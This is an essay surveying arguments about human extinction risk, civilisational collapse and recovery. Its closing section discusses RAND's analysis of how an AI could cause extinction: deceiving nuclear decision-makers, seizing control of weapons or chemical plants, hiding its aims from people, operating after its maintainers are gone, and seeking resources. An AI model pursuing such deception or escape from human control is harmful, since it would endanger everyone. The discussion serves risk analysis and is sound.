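People can also think extinction would be bad without making its prevention their top priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that about two-thirds of Americans and 70% of Chinese respondents thought extinction within a century would be bad. When asked about extinction in isolation, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another survey asked Americans to rank it among eight issues, they put it sixth on average, behind healthcare,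 poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

They did not think the danger was remote, either. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to reach 30% to become the top priority. Coleman and colleagues gave some participants a 10-to-15-minute lesson in expected value, but it did not change how they ranked extinction. Either they were already reasoning roughly in terms of expected value but put the stakes much lower than Bostrom does, or their priorities had some other basis.

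### Who would be harmed?

The fourth premise is that a missing future is bad. One objection is that people who never exist can't be deprived of anything. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Extinction is then bad for the people it kills, and the death of the last 1% adds 80 million victims, roughly the toll of the Second World War, to the nearly 8 billion already dead.

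Parfit rejected such views because of the non-identity problem. Suppose a government adopts a risky energy policy, and centuries later an accident kills thousands of people. By then the policy will have changed who met whom and when they had children, so the victims would never have been born under a safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the policy was not worse for any of them. Yet surely something is wrong with it. Parfit concluded that we need a principle about the quality and quantity of lives rather than about who gains or loses.

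Parfit's energy case supports his view of extinction less than it may seem to, because it compares one set of future people with another. In a later paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, he likewise begins with cases in which the same number of people will exist whatever we do, and argues that it would be better if those who exist are the ones with better lives. To judge extinction, we have to compare a future with people to one without them. Someone can consistently hold that any future generations should have good lives and deny that it matters whether there are any.

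Parfit never claimed to have the principle he needed, and in 1984 he said he had failed to find it. It would have to solve the non-identity problem without implying what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than many billions of people living extremely well. The public seems undecided too. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

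How much turns on this premise is clear from Bostrom's own recent work. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch superintelligent AI if only those alive today count. His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without it. If the launch succeeds, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance of failure, x, satisfies:

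(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any x below about 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Both limits come from comparing an immediate launch with never launching, and Bostrom's fuller models often favour waiting a few years while safety research improves the odds. Still, under maxipok almost any delay is worth accepting for a little more safety, whereas this calculation can favour a gamble that humanity would very probably lose.

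In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls the focus on people alive today in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "very uncharacteristic" of Bostrom. Bostrom has not said that he has changed his mind about future generations. He posted the paper with a warning that it leaves out other important factors, and he left the analysis from the impersonal perspective for later work.

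A choice between two political evils can also depend on how much future generations matter. McMahan (1986) thought a case against nuclear deterrence would be implausible if it rested solely on the claim that it is "better to be red than dead". He based his own case on a wider comparison of nuclear war with Soviet domination. The central assumption of that comparison was that ensuring the existence of future generations matters enormously.

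One can think extinction uniquely bad without adding up happy lives. Greaves points to work by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler and others on reasons that don't depend on total welfare, and Parfit's second camp found such reasons in the arts and sciences. A scientist, for example, may care that someone eventually finishes the work, no matter who. Such reasons support Parfit's ranking of the two losses, but they don't give a figure like 10^16, so it is unclear how heavily they should weigh against other concerns.

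### If the danger never lets up

A person could grant that future lives count in full and still doubt that there will be many of them. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) argues that a higher existential risk can make prevention less urgent, because a humanity in constant danger probably has a short future whatever anyone does this century. Thorstad notes that people who want to make existential risk the priority often think the risk is very high. Ord, for instance, puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

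His simplest model gives every century the same value, v, and the same chance of extinction, r. Surviving the present century is then worth v/r, counting that century and the average number that follow. Now imagine a policy that cuts this century's risk by a tenth and leaves later centuries alone:

- With a risk of 20%, survival is worth 5v. The policy lowers the risk to 18%, and two percentage points of 5v is 0.1v.
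- With a risk of 2%, survival is worth 50v. The policy lowers the risk to 1.8%, and 0.2 percentage points of 50v is again 0.1v.

The policy is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century, which is a great deal but far less than 10 million centuries. Assuming that later centuries are more valuable raises the policy's value, but much more for people who think the risk is low. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the same policy is worth 4.5v at a risk of 20% and nearly 50,000v at 0.2%, where v is the value of the present century.

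Thorstad's point can reverse Parfit's ranking of the two wars. With the population figures used earlier and a constant 20% risk per century, the war that kills 99% of people removes about 1.9 trillion expected years of life, and killing the survivors removes a further 1.6 trillion. But at a constant 0.1% risk per century, losing the survivors is about 275 times worse than losing everyone else.

The usual reply is that the danger will pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If humanity gets through it, the risk falls and humanity can again expect a long future. Thorstad agrees that this would rescue the argument, provided the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards. Cutting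 this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries, or 160 if the later risk is 0.01%. But if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, those figures fall to 0.4 and 3.

He compares this to a person's own life. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, but can expect a long life if they survive, should spend heavily on surviving it. Someone who faces the same daily chance for a year will almost certainly die, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

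Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a short time of perils, and finds them all weak:

- Humanity may grow wiser. He thinks supporters have said too little about how this would happen, or how it could cut the risk many times over.
- Richer societies may spend more on safety. But much of the feared risk comes from new technology, and each country has an incentive to leave the cost of protection to others.
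- People may settle other planets. That would help against asteroids. It would do little in the near term against a hostile superintelligence or an engineered disease, which could travel too.

Thorstad sets aside a fourth reason, that AI itself might end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. This omission matters a lot for people whose main worry is AI, because many of them also expect that advanced AI could make civilisation far more secure if it went well. If they are right about both the danger and the security, the danger is concentrated in one transition, and surviving it is worth a great deal. Thorstad's argument does show that they need the claim about security as well as the claim about danger.

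His critics reply that the case for reducing extinction risk doesn't require confidence in a time of perils. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that even a modest chance of bringing the risk close to zero keeps the expected future very large. Suppose someone gives 99% credence to a permanent risk of 20% per century, and 1% to a time of perils that lasts two centuries and ends with a risk of 0.01% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then adds about 1.7 centuries to humanity's expected future, 17 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that the constant risk may be much lower than Thorstad's pessimist supposes, and quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain either that humanity will last a billion years or that it won't.

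These replies seem right about the averages, because the value of a future grows so fast as the risk falls that optimistic possibilities dominate the average even when they are unlikely. A reader who distrusts decisions driven by unlikely but enormous payoffs will find the replies less convincing, unless Beckstead is right that long survival isn't so unlikely.

### Futures that are neither success nor failure

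William MacAskill and Guive Assadi of the research organisation Forethought accept that the far future matters most but reject maxipok. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, they imagine a world where small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the chance of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts.

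Under maxipok, the world government is the better choice, because it removes an existential risk and a 5% loss is much too small to count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity survives without the world government. Introducing it adds 1 by preventing extinction (one percentage point of 100) and subtracts 5 by making survival worse, for a net loss of 4.

The rule would be safe to follow if Dichotomy were true and futures fell into two clusters. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to think they do. One is that any decent civilisation will eventually work out what is good and do it. They answer that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid learning it.

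Value may also have a ceiling. A future with a hundred billion happy, free people on a restored Earth may already be nearly as good as possible, and many futures might reach that level. But suffering doesn't seem to have a matching limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Some futures could then be so bad that even a slight chance of them would make human survival bad on average, which would undermine both Parfit's third premise and maxipok.

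The remaining reason is that the best use of resources may be more than a thousand times better than nearly any other likely use, which would make those other uses almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but they point out that different groups may divide the resources of space. If one group with good values controlled a third of those resources, the future might be about a third as valuable as the best possible future.

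Whether anyone can use this insight depends on how long smaller improvements last. MacAskill and Assadi think several decisions may become permanent this century, including who controls advanced AI, what rights digital beings have and who owns resources beyond the Earth. They suggest giving major treaties expiry dates and temporarily banning claims to territory in space.

The world-government example, however, assumes lasting effects, which are hard to predict. Extinction is certain to last, but nobody knows whether a clause in a treaty will matter in a million years. Maxipok may still be a fair rule of thumb when lasting effects are that hard to foresee. Bostrom granted that the concept of existential risk is less useful if futures vary continuously between good and bad. Exceptions to maxipok may be common with AI, because some proposals for preventing a disaster would give very few people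 control of the technology. Someone who asked only whether such a plan avoids existential catastrophe could overlook most of what is wrong with it.

### Without special weight on the far future

Someone who gives no special weight to the far future still has strong reasons to prevent extinction. It would kill about 8 billion people, so cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. Thorstad allows that some efforts may cost little enough that their benefits to people alive today justify them, and a government could make that case with ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

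But for this reader, the great difference between Parfit's two wars mostly disappears. A 1% chance of the 99% war means 79.2 million expected deaths, and a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million. This reader should work on whichever disaster is more likely, or easier to prevent, and would have little reason to neglect one that might kill a billion people just because it would leave survivors. A lasting tyranny would still be terrible for the people living under it, but its permanence would add much less to the case for preventing it.

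The same reader also cannot use the simplest argument against the gamble in Bostrom's model, which is that it puts all future generations at risk. They could still object that most people never agreed to it, that the promised 1,400 years may not arrive, or that a few decades of fairly safe life are worth more to them than a small chance of many centuries.

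## Would civilisation recover from a collapse?

Parfit's ranking of the two wars assumes that the survivors of the 99% war would rebuild. *Irrecoverable collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces this assumption to Parfit and notes that existential risk researchers have made it ever since.

The classification of many disasters depends on whether civilisation would recover. A war or pandemic that kills 90% of humanity is catastrophic but not existential if recovery is nearly certain, but if recovery is doubtful, part of the probability of such a disaster counts towards existential risk.

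Civilisational collapse here means a worldwide loss of industry, large states and most of the population, with some survivors, and it has never happened. Historians use "collapse" for something that has happened many times. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter, whom Roman cites in *Theories and Models*, defines it as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established social and political complexity.

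### Three probabilities

The chance that humanity loses its future through a collapse is a product of three numbers:

P(unrecoverable collapse) = P(catastrophe) × P(collapse, if there is a catastrophe) × P(no recovery, if there is a collapse)

"No recovery" means that the survivors either die out or live on but never regain an advanced civilisation. The figures below are invented to show how the multiplication works.

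| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a global catastrophe this century | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that it causes a worldwide collapse | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that civilisation never recovers | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of an unrecoverable collapse | 0.01% | 3% |

The pessimist's estimate is 300 times the optimist's. Theirs differ by a factor of 3 on the chance of a catastrophe, 4 on the chance that it causes a collapse, and 25 on the chance that civilisation never recovers, so most of their disagreement is about what survivors could do. Even the pessimist expects civilisation to recover from three-quarters of collapses. Of the pessimist's 12% chance of collapse, 3 percentage points are therefore unrecoverable and fall above the upper line, while the other 9 fall below it.

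The same collapse has a slightly different status under Greaves's definition. If it brings a 25% chance of losing the whole future and a 75% chance of losing almost nothing, it destroys about a quarter of the future's expected value. That is too little to make the collapse itself an existential catastrophe, whether the threshold is 50% or 90%, though it would still be one of the largest sources of existential risk anyone had ever faced.

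### Would a catastrophe cause a collapse?

A disaster may kill more people by breaking the systems they depend on than it kills directly. The economist Robin Hanson gives two main reasons in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007). Modern production needs electricity, water, transport, food and many other things at once, and a long failure of any one can stop the rest. Cooperation also depends on people expecting a future in which their reputation matters. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe may take one when his life is at stake. Other people then expect to get away with theft, and others stop making things worth stealing.

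Hanson finds a hint of this multiplying effect in disaster statistics. For many kinds of disaster, the chance that an event exceeds a severity s roughly follows a power law:

P(S > s) = k × s^(−α)

With an exponent α of 1, events at least twice as severe are half as frequent. With an exponent of 0.41, they are about 25% less frequent, so the largest events account for most of the harm. Earthquakes have an exponent of about 1 when researchers measure energy, but 0.41 when they count deaths. Deaths therefore seem to rise more than proportionally with an earthquake's energy. Hanson grants that social collapse is only one possible explanation for this. The data also contain no event that killed most of humanity.

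In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez cites an experiment in which people ran an imaginary power company supplying ten cities. Those who could save money by shifting spare power between cities were 35 times more likely to suffer a total failure. But she doubts that a pandemic that killed half of humanity without damaging buildings or the climate would cause critical systems to fail everywhere. Four billion people would remain, and some regions would probably keep their power and water running.

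A reader's reply to Rodriguez goes further, arguing that half as many people would need half as much food and could keep the better half of the farms, oil wells and power plants. It adds that agriculture makes up only about 5% of the world economy, much of it luxuries, so there would be plenty of spare workers. Another reply objects that workers might not turn up while a disease was killing half the people who caught it, and that the army could not replace them. The first reply is persuasive about physical capacity, but the objection is about behaviour, and nobody has observed how people would behave in a disaster of that size.

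### Would enough people survive?

Rodriguez assumed for the sake of argument that critical systems had failed everywhere, and asked whether extinction would follow within about a generation. She worked through three cases.

| Killed at the start | Survivors at the start | Other damage | Survivors after famine and fighting | Chance of extinction, in her words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | 10 to 100 million | Exceedingly unlikely |
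| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | As above, perhaps with biological weapons | Probably tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

In Rodriguez's account of the first case, humanity would survive, but most of the initial survivors would die. Stored food and water would support billions of people for several months to a year, but armed groups would seize much of it. Once the population had shrunk to what the remaining supplies could support, people would have less reason to fight, and the stocks might last a decade or more. She calls this time the grace period, because survivors could use it to learn to farm, fish and hunt.

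Many survivors would need to learn how to live off the land. Rodriguez recounts how the Franklin expedition, more than 100 trained and well-supplied men, died in the Arctic while the Inuit lived there comfortably. But one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers who already know how to grow food where they live. Others would have knives, matches, plastic sheeting and written instructions. Rodriguez checked a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that stranded explorers had lacked, and found nearly all of it or a close substitute.

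She thinks dispersal protects the species most. If survivors live in n separate groups, each group has a chance q of dying out, and their fates are independent, then:

P(extinction) = q^n

If 800,000 people lived in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group would die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people lived in 80 groups of 10,000, each with the same 99% chance, it would be 45%. But Rodriguez thinks groups that large would do much better, and if each had a 90% chance of dying out, the chance of losing all 80 would fall to about 1 in 5,000.

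These results depend heavily on the assumption that each group's fate is independent of the others'. A long winter, a persistent disease or a general breakdown of trust could strike all the groups together. If there is a 5% chance of a shared shock that nobody can survive, extinction is at least 5% likely however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that correlation would raise her estimates of extinction risk, but suggests it would be weak because groups would live far apart, rarely meet and face different local conditions. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

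The minimum viable population is the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to last. Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Hanson assumes 100 people living close together, partly because genetic studies suggest that groups of about 70 settled Polynesia and the Americas. He also mentions estimates of around 10,000 for a functioning sexual species. A population that falls below the minimum may still survive. Rodriguez notes that 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, although they have higher rates of some genetic diseases.

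Genetic evidence supports the idea that a few hundred people can be enough to found a population. That evidence is less relevant to unprepared survivors of a collapse, because the settlers of Polynesia were skilled sailors who brought their crops with them. Scattered survivors would also have to find each other. If 800,000 people were spread evenly over the world's land in bands of ten, each band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. Rodriguez expects bands to meet within a generation unless fear of disease keeps them apart, though she says she spent about an hour on the question.

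Hanson extended the power law for war deaths to events large enough to kill everyone, and his result depends heavily on how much people differ in their ability to survive. If survival depends almost entirely on the strength of the disaster, so that a disaster leaves either many survivors or none, his curve gives roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an event that kills everyone. If people differ greatly in location, wealth, health and stored supplies, the chance drops below 1 in 3 million. We can't tell from the data which assumption is right. Rodriguez's argument relies on something like the second, and she has good grounds for it, because it is hard to think of a disaster that would hit a Siberian village and a New Zealand farm equally hard.

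For disasters where such differences matter, Hanson suggests underground refuges that could keep a small group alive. He would fill them with practising hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers rather than engineers, because 100 people cannot run an industrial society and may be too few even for farming.

### Food after a nuclear war

Nuclear war is the case modelled in the most detail. Burning cities could send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues modelled how different amounts of soot would affect climate, crops and fisheries, then calculated how many people the remaining food could support without international trade. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia, with most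 starving in countries that had not been bombed.

Those figures combine well-tested crop science with much less certain estimates of soot, which depend on which cities burn, how fiercely, and how high the smoke rises. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would reach the upper atmosphere to cause a nuclear winter. Other climate scientists disputed their assumptions about the fires. In 2025, the US National Academies reviewed the sequence from weapons to fires to food and called for better data and modelling. The 5 billion figure is therefore a serious estimate of what could happen in a severe case, not a forecast for nuclear war in general.

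Even 5 billion deaths would leave at least a billion people alive. Rodriguez expects a nuclear war between the United States and Russia to cool the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30°C and the Southern by only 5 to 10°C, for up to about ten years. New Zealand, Australia and parts of South America and Africa might still grow food. She estimates, by simple scaling from a 1983 study, that lethal fallout might cover up to 7.5% of the Northern Hemisphere's land. A great many people could live in that area, but most of the hemisphere's land would remain usable.

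Resilient foods, which people can produce with little sunlight or little industry, could reduce the famine. Examples include seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre, and cold-tolerant crops. Morgan Rivers and colleagues concluded in 2024 that adapting the food system could greatly reduce a famine of this kind if trade continued. 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse*, a collection of interviews, also covers low-cost, low-tech ways to feed everyone in a catastrophe.

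A collapse would probably end trade, which would make recovery harder. In a reply to Rodriguez, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which researches resilient foods, notes that cold-tolerant crops could probably grow in the tropics during a nuclear winter. But farmers now grow these crops far from the tropics, so someone would have to transport the seed. ALLFED's director, David Denkenberger, does not expect humanity to fall below the minimum viable population even in a severe case, but he considers the chance of extinction too large to ignore.

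### Could survivors rebuild industry?

Survivors would have to industrialise again for civilisation to recover. Rodriguez's 2020 analysis deliberately left out the possibility that they never do, and there is less evidence on that question.

Farming would probably return. People in several separate regions began domesticating plants soon after the last ice age ended, about 11,700 years ago, which suggests that humans readily take up farming in a stable climate. If the collapse spared subsistence farmers, farming would continue without interruption.

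The recovery of industry is harder to judge, because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Some historians think that the Roman Empire or Song-dynasty China came close to industrialising. Others think Britain needed an unusual mixture of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture of invention. Since British methods spread around the world, nobody can know how long other societies would have taken to industrialise by themselves.

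Survivors would know that industry was possible, which would give them a great advantage over eighteenth-century Britons. About 80,000 of the world's roughly 2.6 million libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and would be unlikely to take part in a nuclear war. Books in dry places can last for centuries, so survivors could read about germs, crop rotation and electric generators instead of having to rediscover them.

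But books do not preserve every skill. Doctors and engineers learn much of their work from experienced colleagues, and small populations lose skills when nobody surpasses the previous generation. After Rome fell, Europeans largely stopped building in concrete for more than a thousand years, even though they could still inspect the Pantheon's concrete dome.

The most common worry is fuel. Miners took the coal nearest the surface first, and survivors could not extract much of the rest without the machinery they would be trying to rebuild. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* compares this to an apple tree whose lowest fruit has been picked: each time civilisation collapses, returning to a given level of technology is harder. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), thinks civilisation would very probably recover even after losing 99% of the population, but he thinks easily accessible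 fossil fuel could be crucial and argues for leaving some in the ground.

Metals are less of a problem, since the ruins would hold enormous amounts of refined steel, copper and aluminium. Phosphorus for fertiliser is somewhere in between. Farm runoff has carried much of it into rivers and seas, but survivors could start with manure and crushed bones.

Hanson thinks the depletion of natural resources would "probably matter little", because growth rates do not seem to depend much on them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Japan grew rich with little oil of its own but could buy it from other countries, and a world in collapse would have nobody to buy from. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, suggests substitutes for fossil fuels. Charcoal burns hotter than coal and forests grow back, while wind and water can drive both machines and generators.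 Haydn Belfield, who contributed a chapter on collapse and recovery to *How Worlds Collapse*, expects rebuilding to be easier and faster than the first time, even after accounting for depletion.

Whether charcoal could power a growing industrial economy is uncertain. If energy stayed expensive, the economy might not grow faster than the population, and people could remain near subsistence for a very long time. The only evidence is one industrial revolution that happened to run on coal.

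Estimates of how long recovery would take vary widely. Hanson suggests it would take up to 20,000 years, starting from about 100 hunter-gatherers. Farming populations used to double about every thousand years, so 20,000 years allows twenty doublings, enough to multiply the population by a million. Rodriguez guesses that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years if Britain's industrialisation was unremarkable, and 1,000 to 33,000 years if it was lucky.

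Delay alone would rarely be fatal. The long history of *Homo* suggests that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out the genus in a given year. At that rate, people would have about a 96% chance of lasting 33,000 years. Hanson comments that, on a cosmic scale, it hardly matters whether recovery takes one thousand years or one hundred thousand.

This reasoning assumes that the world is no more dangerous than it was for our ancestors, but climate change may make it more dangerous. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* reports an assessment of 16 parts of the climate system that could pass a point beyond which change sustains itself. Six of them are likely to do so at 1.5 to 2°C of warming. Rodriguez has since become somewhat more worried about permanent stagnation, mainly because extreme warming could last for hundreds of thousands of years and make farming harder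 than it was for the first farmers.

### What past collapses can show

Many societies have recovered from disasters. *What We Owe the Future* notes that European wages more than doubled in the century after the Black Death, and that some economic historians credit the plague with speeding up later growth. In Hiroshima, people were withdrawing money from the ruined Bank of Japan within days of the atomic bomb, although fire had destroyed most account records and staff had to take customers at their word.

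MacAskill admits that he picked striking examples of fast recovery. The city of Rome recovered much more slowly. It had about a million inhabitants in the first two centuries AD and did not pass that number again until the 1930s.

During Rome's long decline, civilisation carried on in China, India and the eastern half of the empire, and western Europe later learned from several of them. Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan. A worldwide collapse would leave no unaffected region to send food, teachers or machinery. Quick local recoveries are therefore weak evidence of how quickly the world would recover, though they are better evidence that people do not give up.

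Luke Kemp, who wrote *Democratising Risk* with Cremer, studied the fall of states across several thousand years for *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He argues that many of them existed to extract wealth from their subjects, and that ordinary people were often healthier and freer after they fell. For example, people seem to have grown taller after the fall of Rome. The records left by an empire's rulers can therefore make its fall look much worse than it was for its farmers.

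Kemp expects a modern collapse to be harsher than past ones. A Roman peasant who stopped paying taxes could still grow wheat, while most people in rich countries depend on supermarkets and couldn't feed themselves for a month. Ancient rulers also had no nuclear weapons. His history supports the view that people can live without large states, which helps the case for survival. But it can't show whether they would rebuild an industrial civilisation, because none has ever fallen.

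### A second disaster

A population in the tens of thousands could not absorb shocks that eight billion people would barely notice. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, treat existential risk as a product:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an outside danger, such as a drought. Vulnerability is a weakness in the society it strikes, and exposure is the extent to which that society comes into contact with the hazard. A collapse could multiply the risk from an unchanged hazard by destroying the grain stores and hospitals that now make most droughts survivable. Liu and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on single spectacular events and neglected slower combinations of this kind.

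Rodriguez excluded such sequences from her estimates, except for disasters and fighting in the early aftermath. The deadliest year for natural disasters in the last century was 1931, when they killed just under 0.2% of the world's population. That low death rate is reassuring if survivors are scattered across continents, but if the only habitable land were a corner of Australia, one bad decade there might kill everyone left.

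The risk from leftover weapons is harder to dismiss. Rodriguez doubts that people who can barely feed themselves could launch nuclear missiles or spread a pathogen around a world without air travel. One reply to her analysis is that, as survivors recovered, they might regain the ability to use powerful weapons long before they rebuilt treaties, stable borders or a chain of command. They might also want revenge, particularly if the first disaster was an attack. None of this accounts for an enemy that keeps hunting survivors, such as a hostile AI.

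Civilisation might also rebuild completely and then collapse again. Suppose the chance of recovery is 95% after the first collapse, 85% after the second and 70% after the third, because each industrial age uses up more of the easily mined coal. The chance of recovering all three times is then about 57%. So someone who is confident that humanity would recover once can still doubt that it would recover many times. How much this matters depends on how often industrial civilisations collapse, which is hard to estimate because there has been only one.

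### Worse values

A civilisation that recovered from collapse might regain its technology but not its moral values. *What We Owe the Future* reports that 10 to 20% of the population was enslaved in many farming societies, and that even in the early nineteenth century less than 1% of people lived in a democracy. If the survivors' descendants went through another long agricultural age, they would live under conditions in which slavery and autocracy were once common, and they might carry both into their own industrial revolution.

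Rodriguez is more hopeful, since religions and legal traditions have often outlasted buildings and machines. Survivors would also have books describing how earlier societies abolished slavery. But oppressive traditions last too, and a century of violent competition might favour groups that trusted strangers least. Some changes could be for the better, since people who remembered a nuclear war might take more care with dangerous technology. There is hardly any evidence about which effect would be larger, so any estimate is mostly judgement.

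Under the expected-value definition, whether a collapse is an existential catastrophe depends on both the chance of recovery and the value of the civilisation that is rebuilt. Suppose the future is worth 100 before a collapse, there is a 75% chance of recovery, and failure to recover is worth nothing. If the rebuilt civilisation is as good as ours would have been, the expected value falls to 75, a loss of 25. If it is worth only 60, the expected value falls to 45, a loss of 55. If the threshold is a 50% loss of expected value, the collapse in the second case is an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, even though civilisation will probably recover.

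## Could an AI-caused disaster kill everyone?

Scattered survivors would probably keep the species going after most disasters. A mass-casualty event would cause extinction only if something also killed the initial survivors, who are the hardest people to reach.

Suppose a disease infects 99% of humanity and kills 99.99% of the people it infects. Out of 8 billion people, about 800,000 would survive the infection, and another 80 million would never catch it. A deadlier disease would barely change the number of survivors, because 99% of them would never have caught it. Anyone who argues that a disaster could kill everyone therefore has to explain how it would reach people on remote islands, in mountain villages and in hiding.

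People who warn about AI seldom explain how a disaster it caused could kill everyone. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, noted a lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could come to threaten humanity. One of the few detailed attempts came from people who doubted that such an account could be given.

### RAND's attempt to disprove its own hypothesis

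In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. In a Scientific American opinion piece, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that the team thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to kill them all with any tool it might have. They then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong.

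RAND's report "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" examined only whether an AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether one would try. It did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, however many people died. It considered how an AI might exploit three dangers often called existential: nuclear war, disease and climate change. It gave no probability, because its researchers doubted that such estimates help policymakers.

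**Nuclear war.** The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, lists three ways AI could lead to nuclear war: governments could give it a role in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), the RAND team judged that strict safeguards currently rule this out, but that giving AI a role in launch decisions could change that.

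Vermeer argues that some people would probably survive even if safeguards failed and an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. The war would be cataclysmic, but the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

A commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* came to a different view in October 2026. Dockrill (2026) reports in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that the commission examined 17 threats and rated two as having "extinction potential" before 2100: malicious AI, including its use to create bioweapons, and nuclear war followed by famine. The commission thought both outcomes improbable, so part of the disagreement may be about how unlikely extinction can be and still count as a risk. On nuclear war alone, RAND seems to have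 the better case, because even in the worst famine that Xia and colleagues modelled, billions of people would survive, many of them far from any target.

**An engineered pandemic.** Vermeer and his colleagues took this scenario more seriously. They thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could help it spread quickly around the world. The main barrier was that communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and an attacker would have to find and kill them some other way. The team could not determine whether the scenario posed a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

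**Deliberate climate change.** Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that an amount smaller than the world's yearly output of plastic could leave nowhere habitable. More carbon dioxide alone would not be enough, in the team's view, because people could move towards the poles. The report calls the release of industrial gases "a true extinction threat" and says it could falsify the hypothesis. But the team found it unclear what AI would contribute. Such a scheme would need a great deal of chemical manufacturing, which someone would have to hide from international monitoring for long enough to matter.

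AI therefore has the least obvious role in the scenario with the clearest route to extinction. Its role in the pandemic scenario is obvious, but that scenario lacks the final step to extinction.

An attacker could also combine methods, as the report acknowledges, and each would then need to do less by itself. Vermeer and his colleagues did not analyse combinations in as much depth as single methods. This is a significant gap, because they reached their reassuring conclusion about nuclear war by considering it alone.

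### What an AI would need

In all three scenarios, the team concluded, an AI system would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not find out what it is doing
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it are gone

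If the AI lacks any one of the four, they expect the attempt to fail. According to Vermeer, none of the scenarios could happen by accident, and each would be immensely hard to carry out. But he thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to, since developers are already working on more autonomous systems and have seen AI deceive people.

The first requirement is the most debatable, because it follows from the scenarios the team chose, all of which involve a weapon or something used as one. People have driven many species to extinction without intending to, by clearing forests and hunting for food. An AI system that ran a vast industry of its own, and had no aim that involved human welfare, might do the same to us by taking over farmland or heating the planet. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that resources and freedom of action are useful for many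 goals, so a system could do enormous harm in pursuing them without any hostility to people. They add that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power. Extinction without hostile intent would still require an AI that people cannot stop, so dropping the first requirement on RAND's list makes the others harder to meet.

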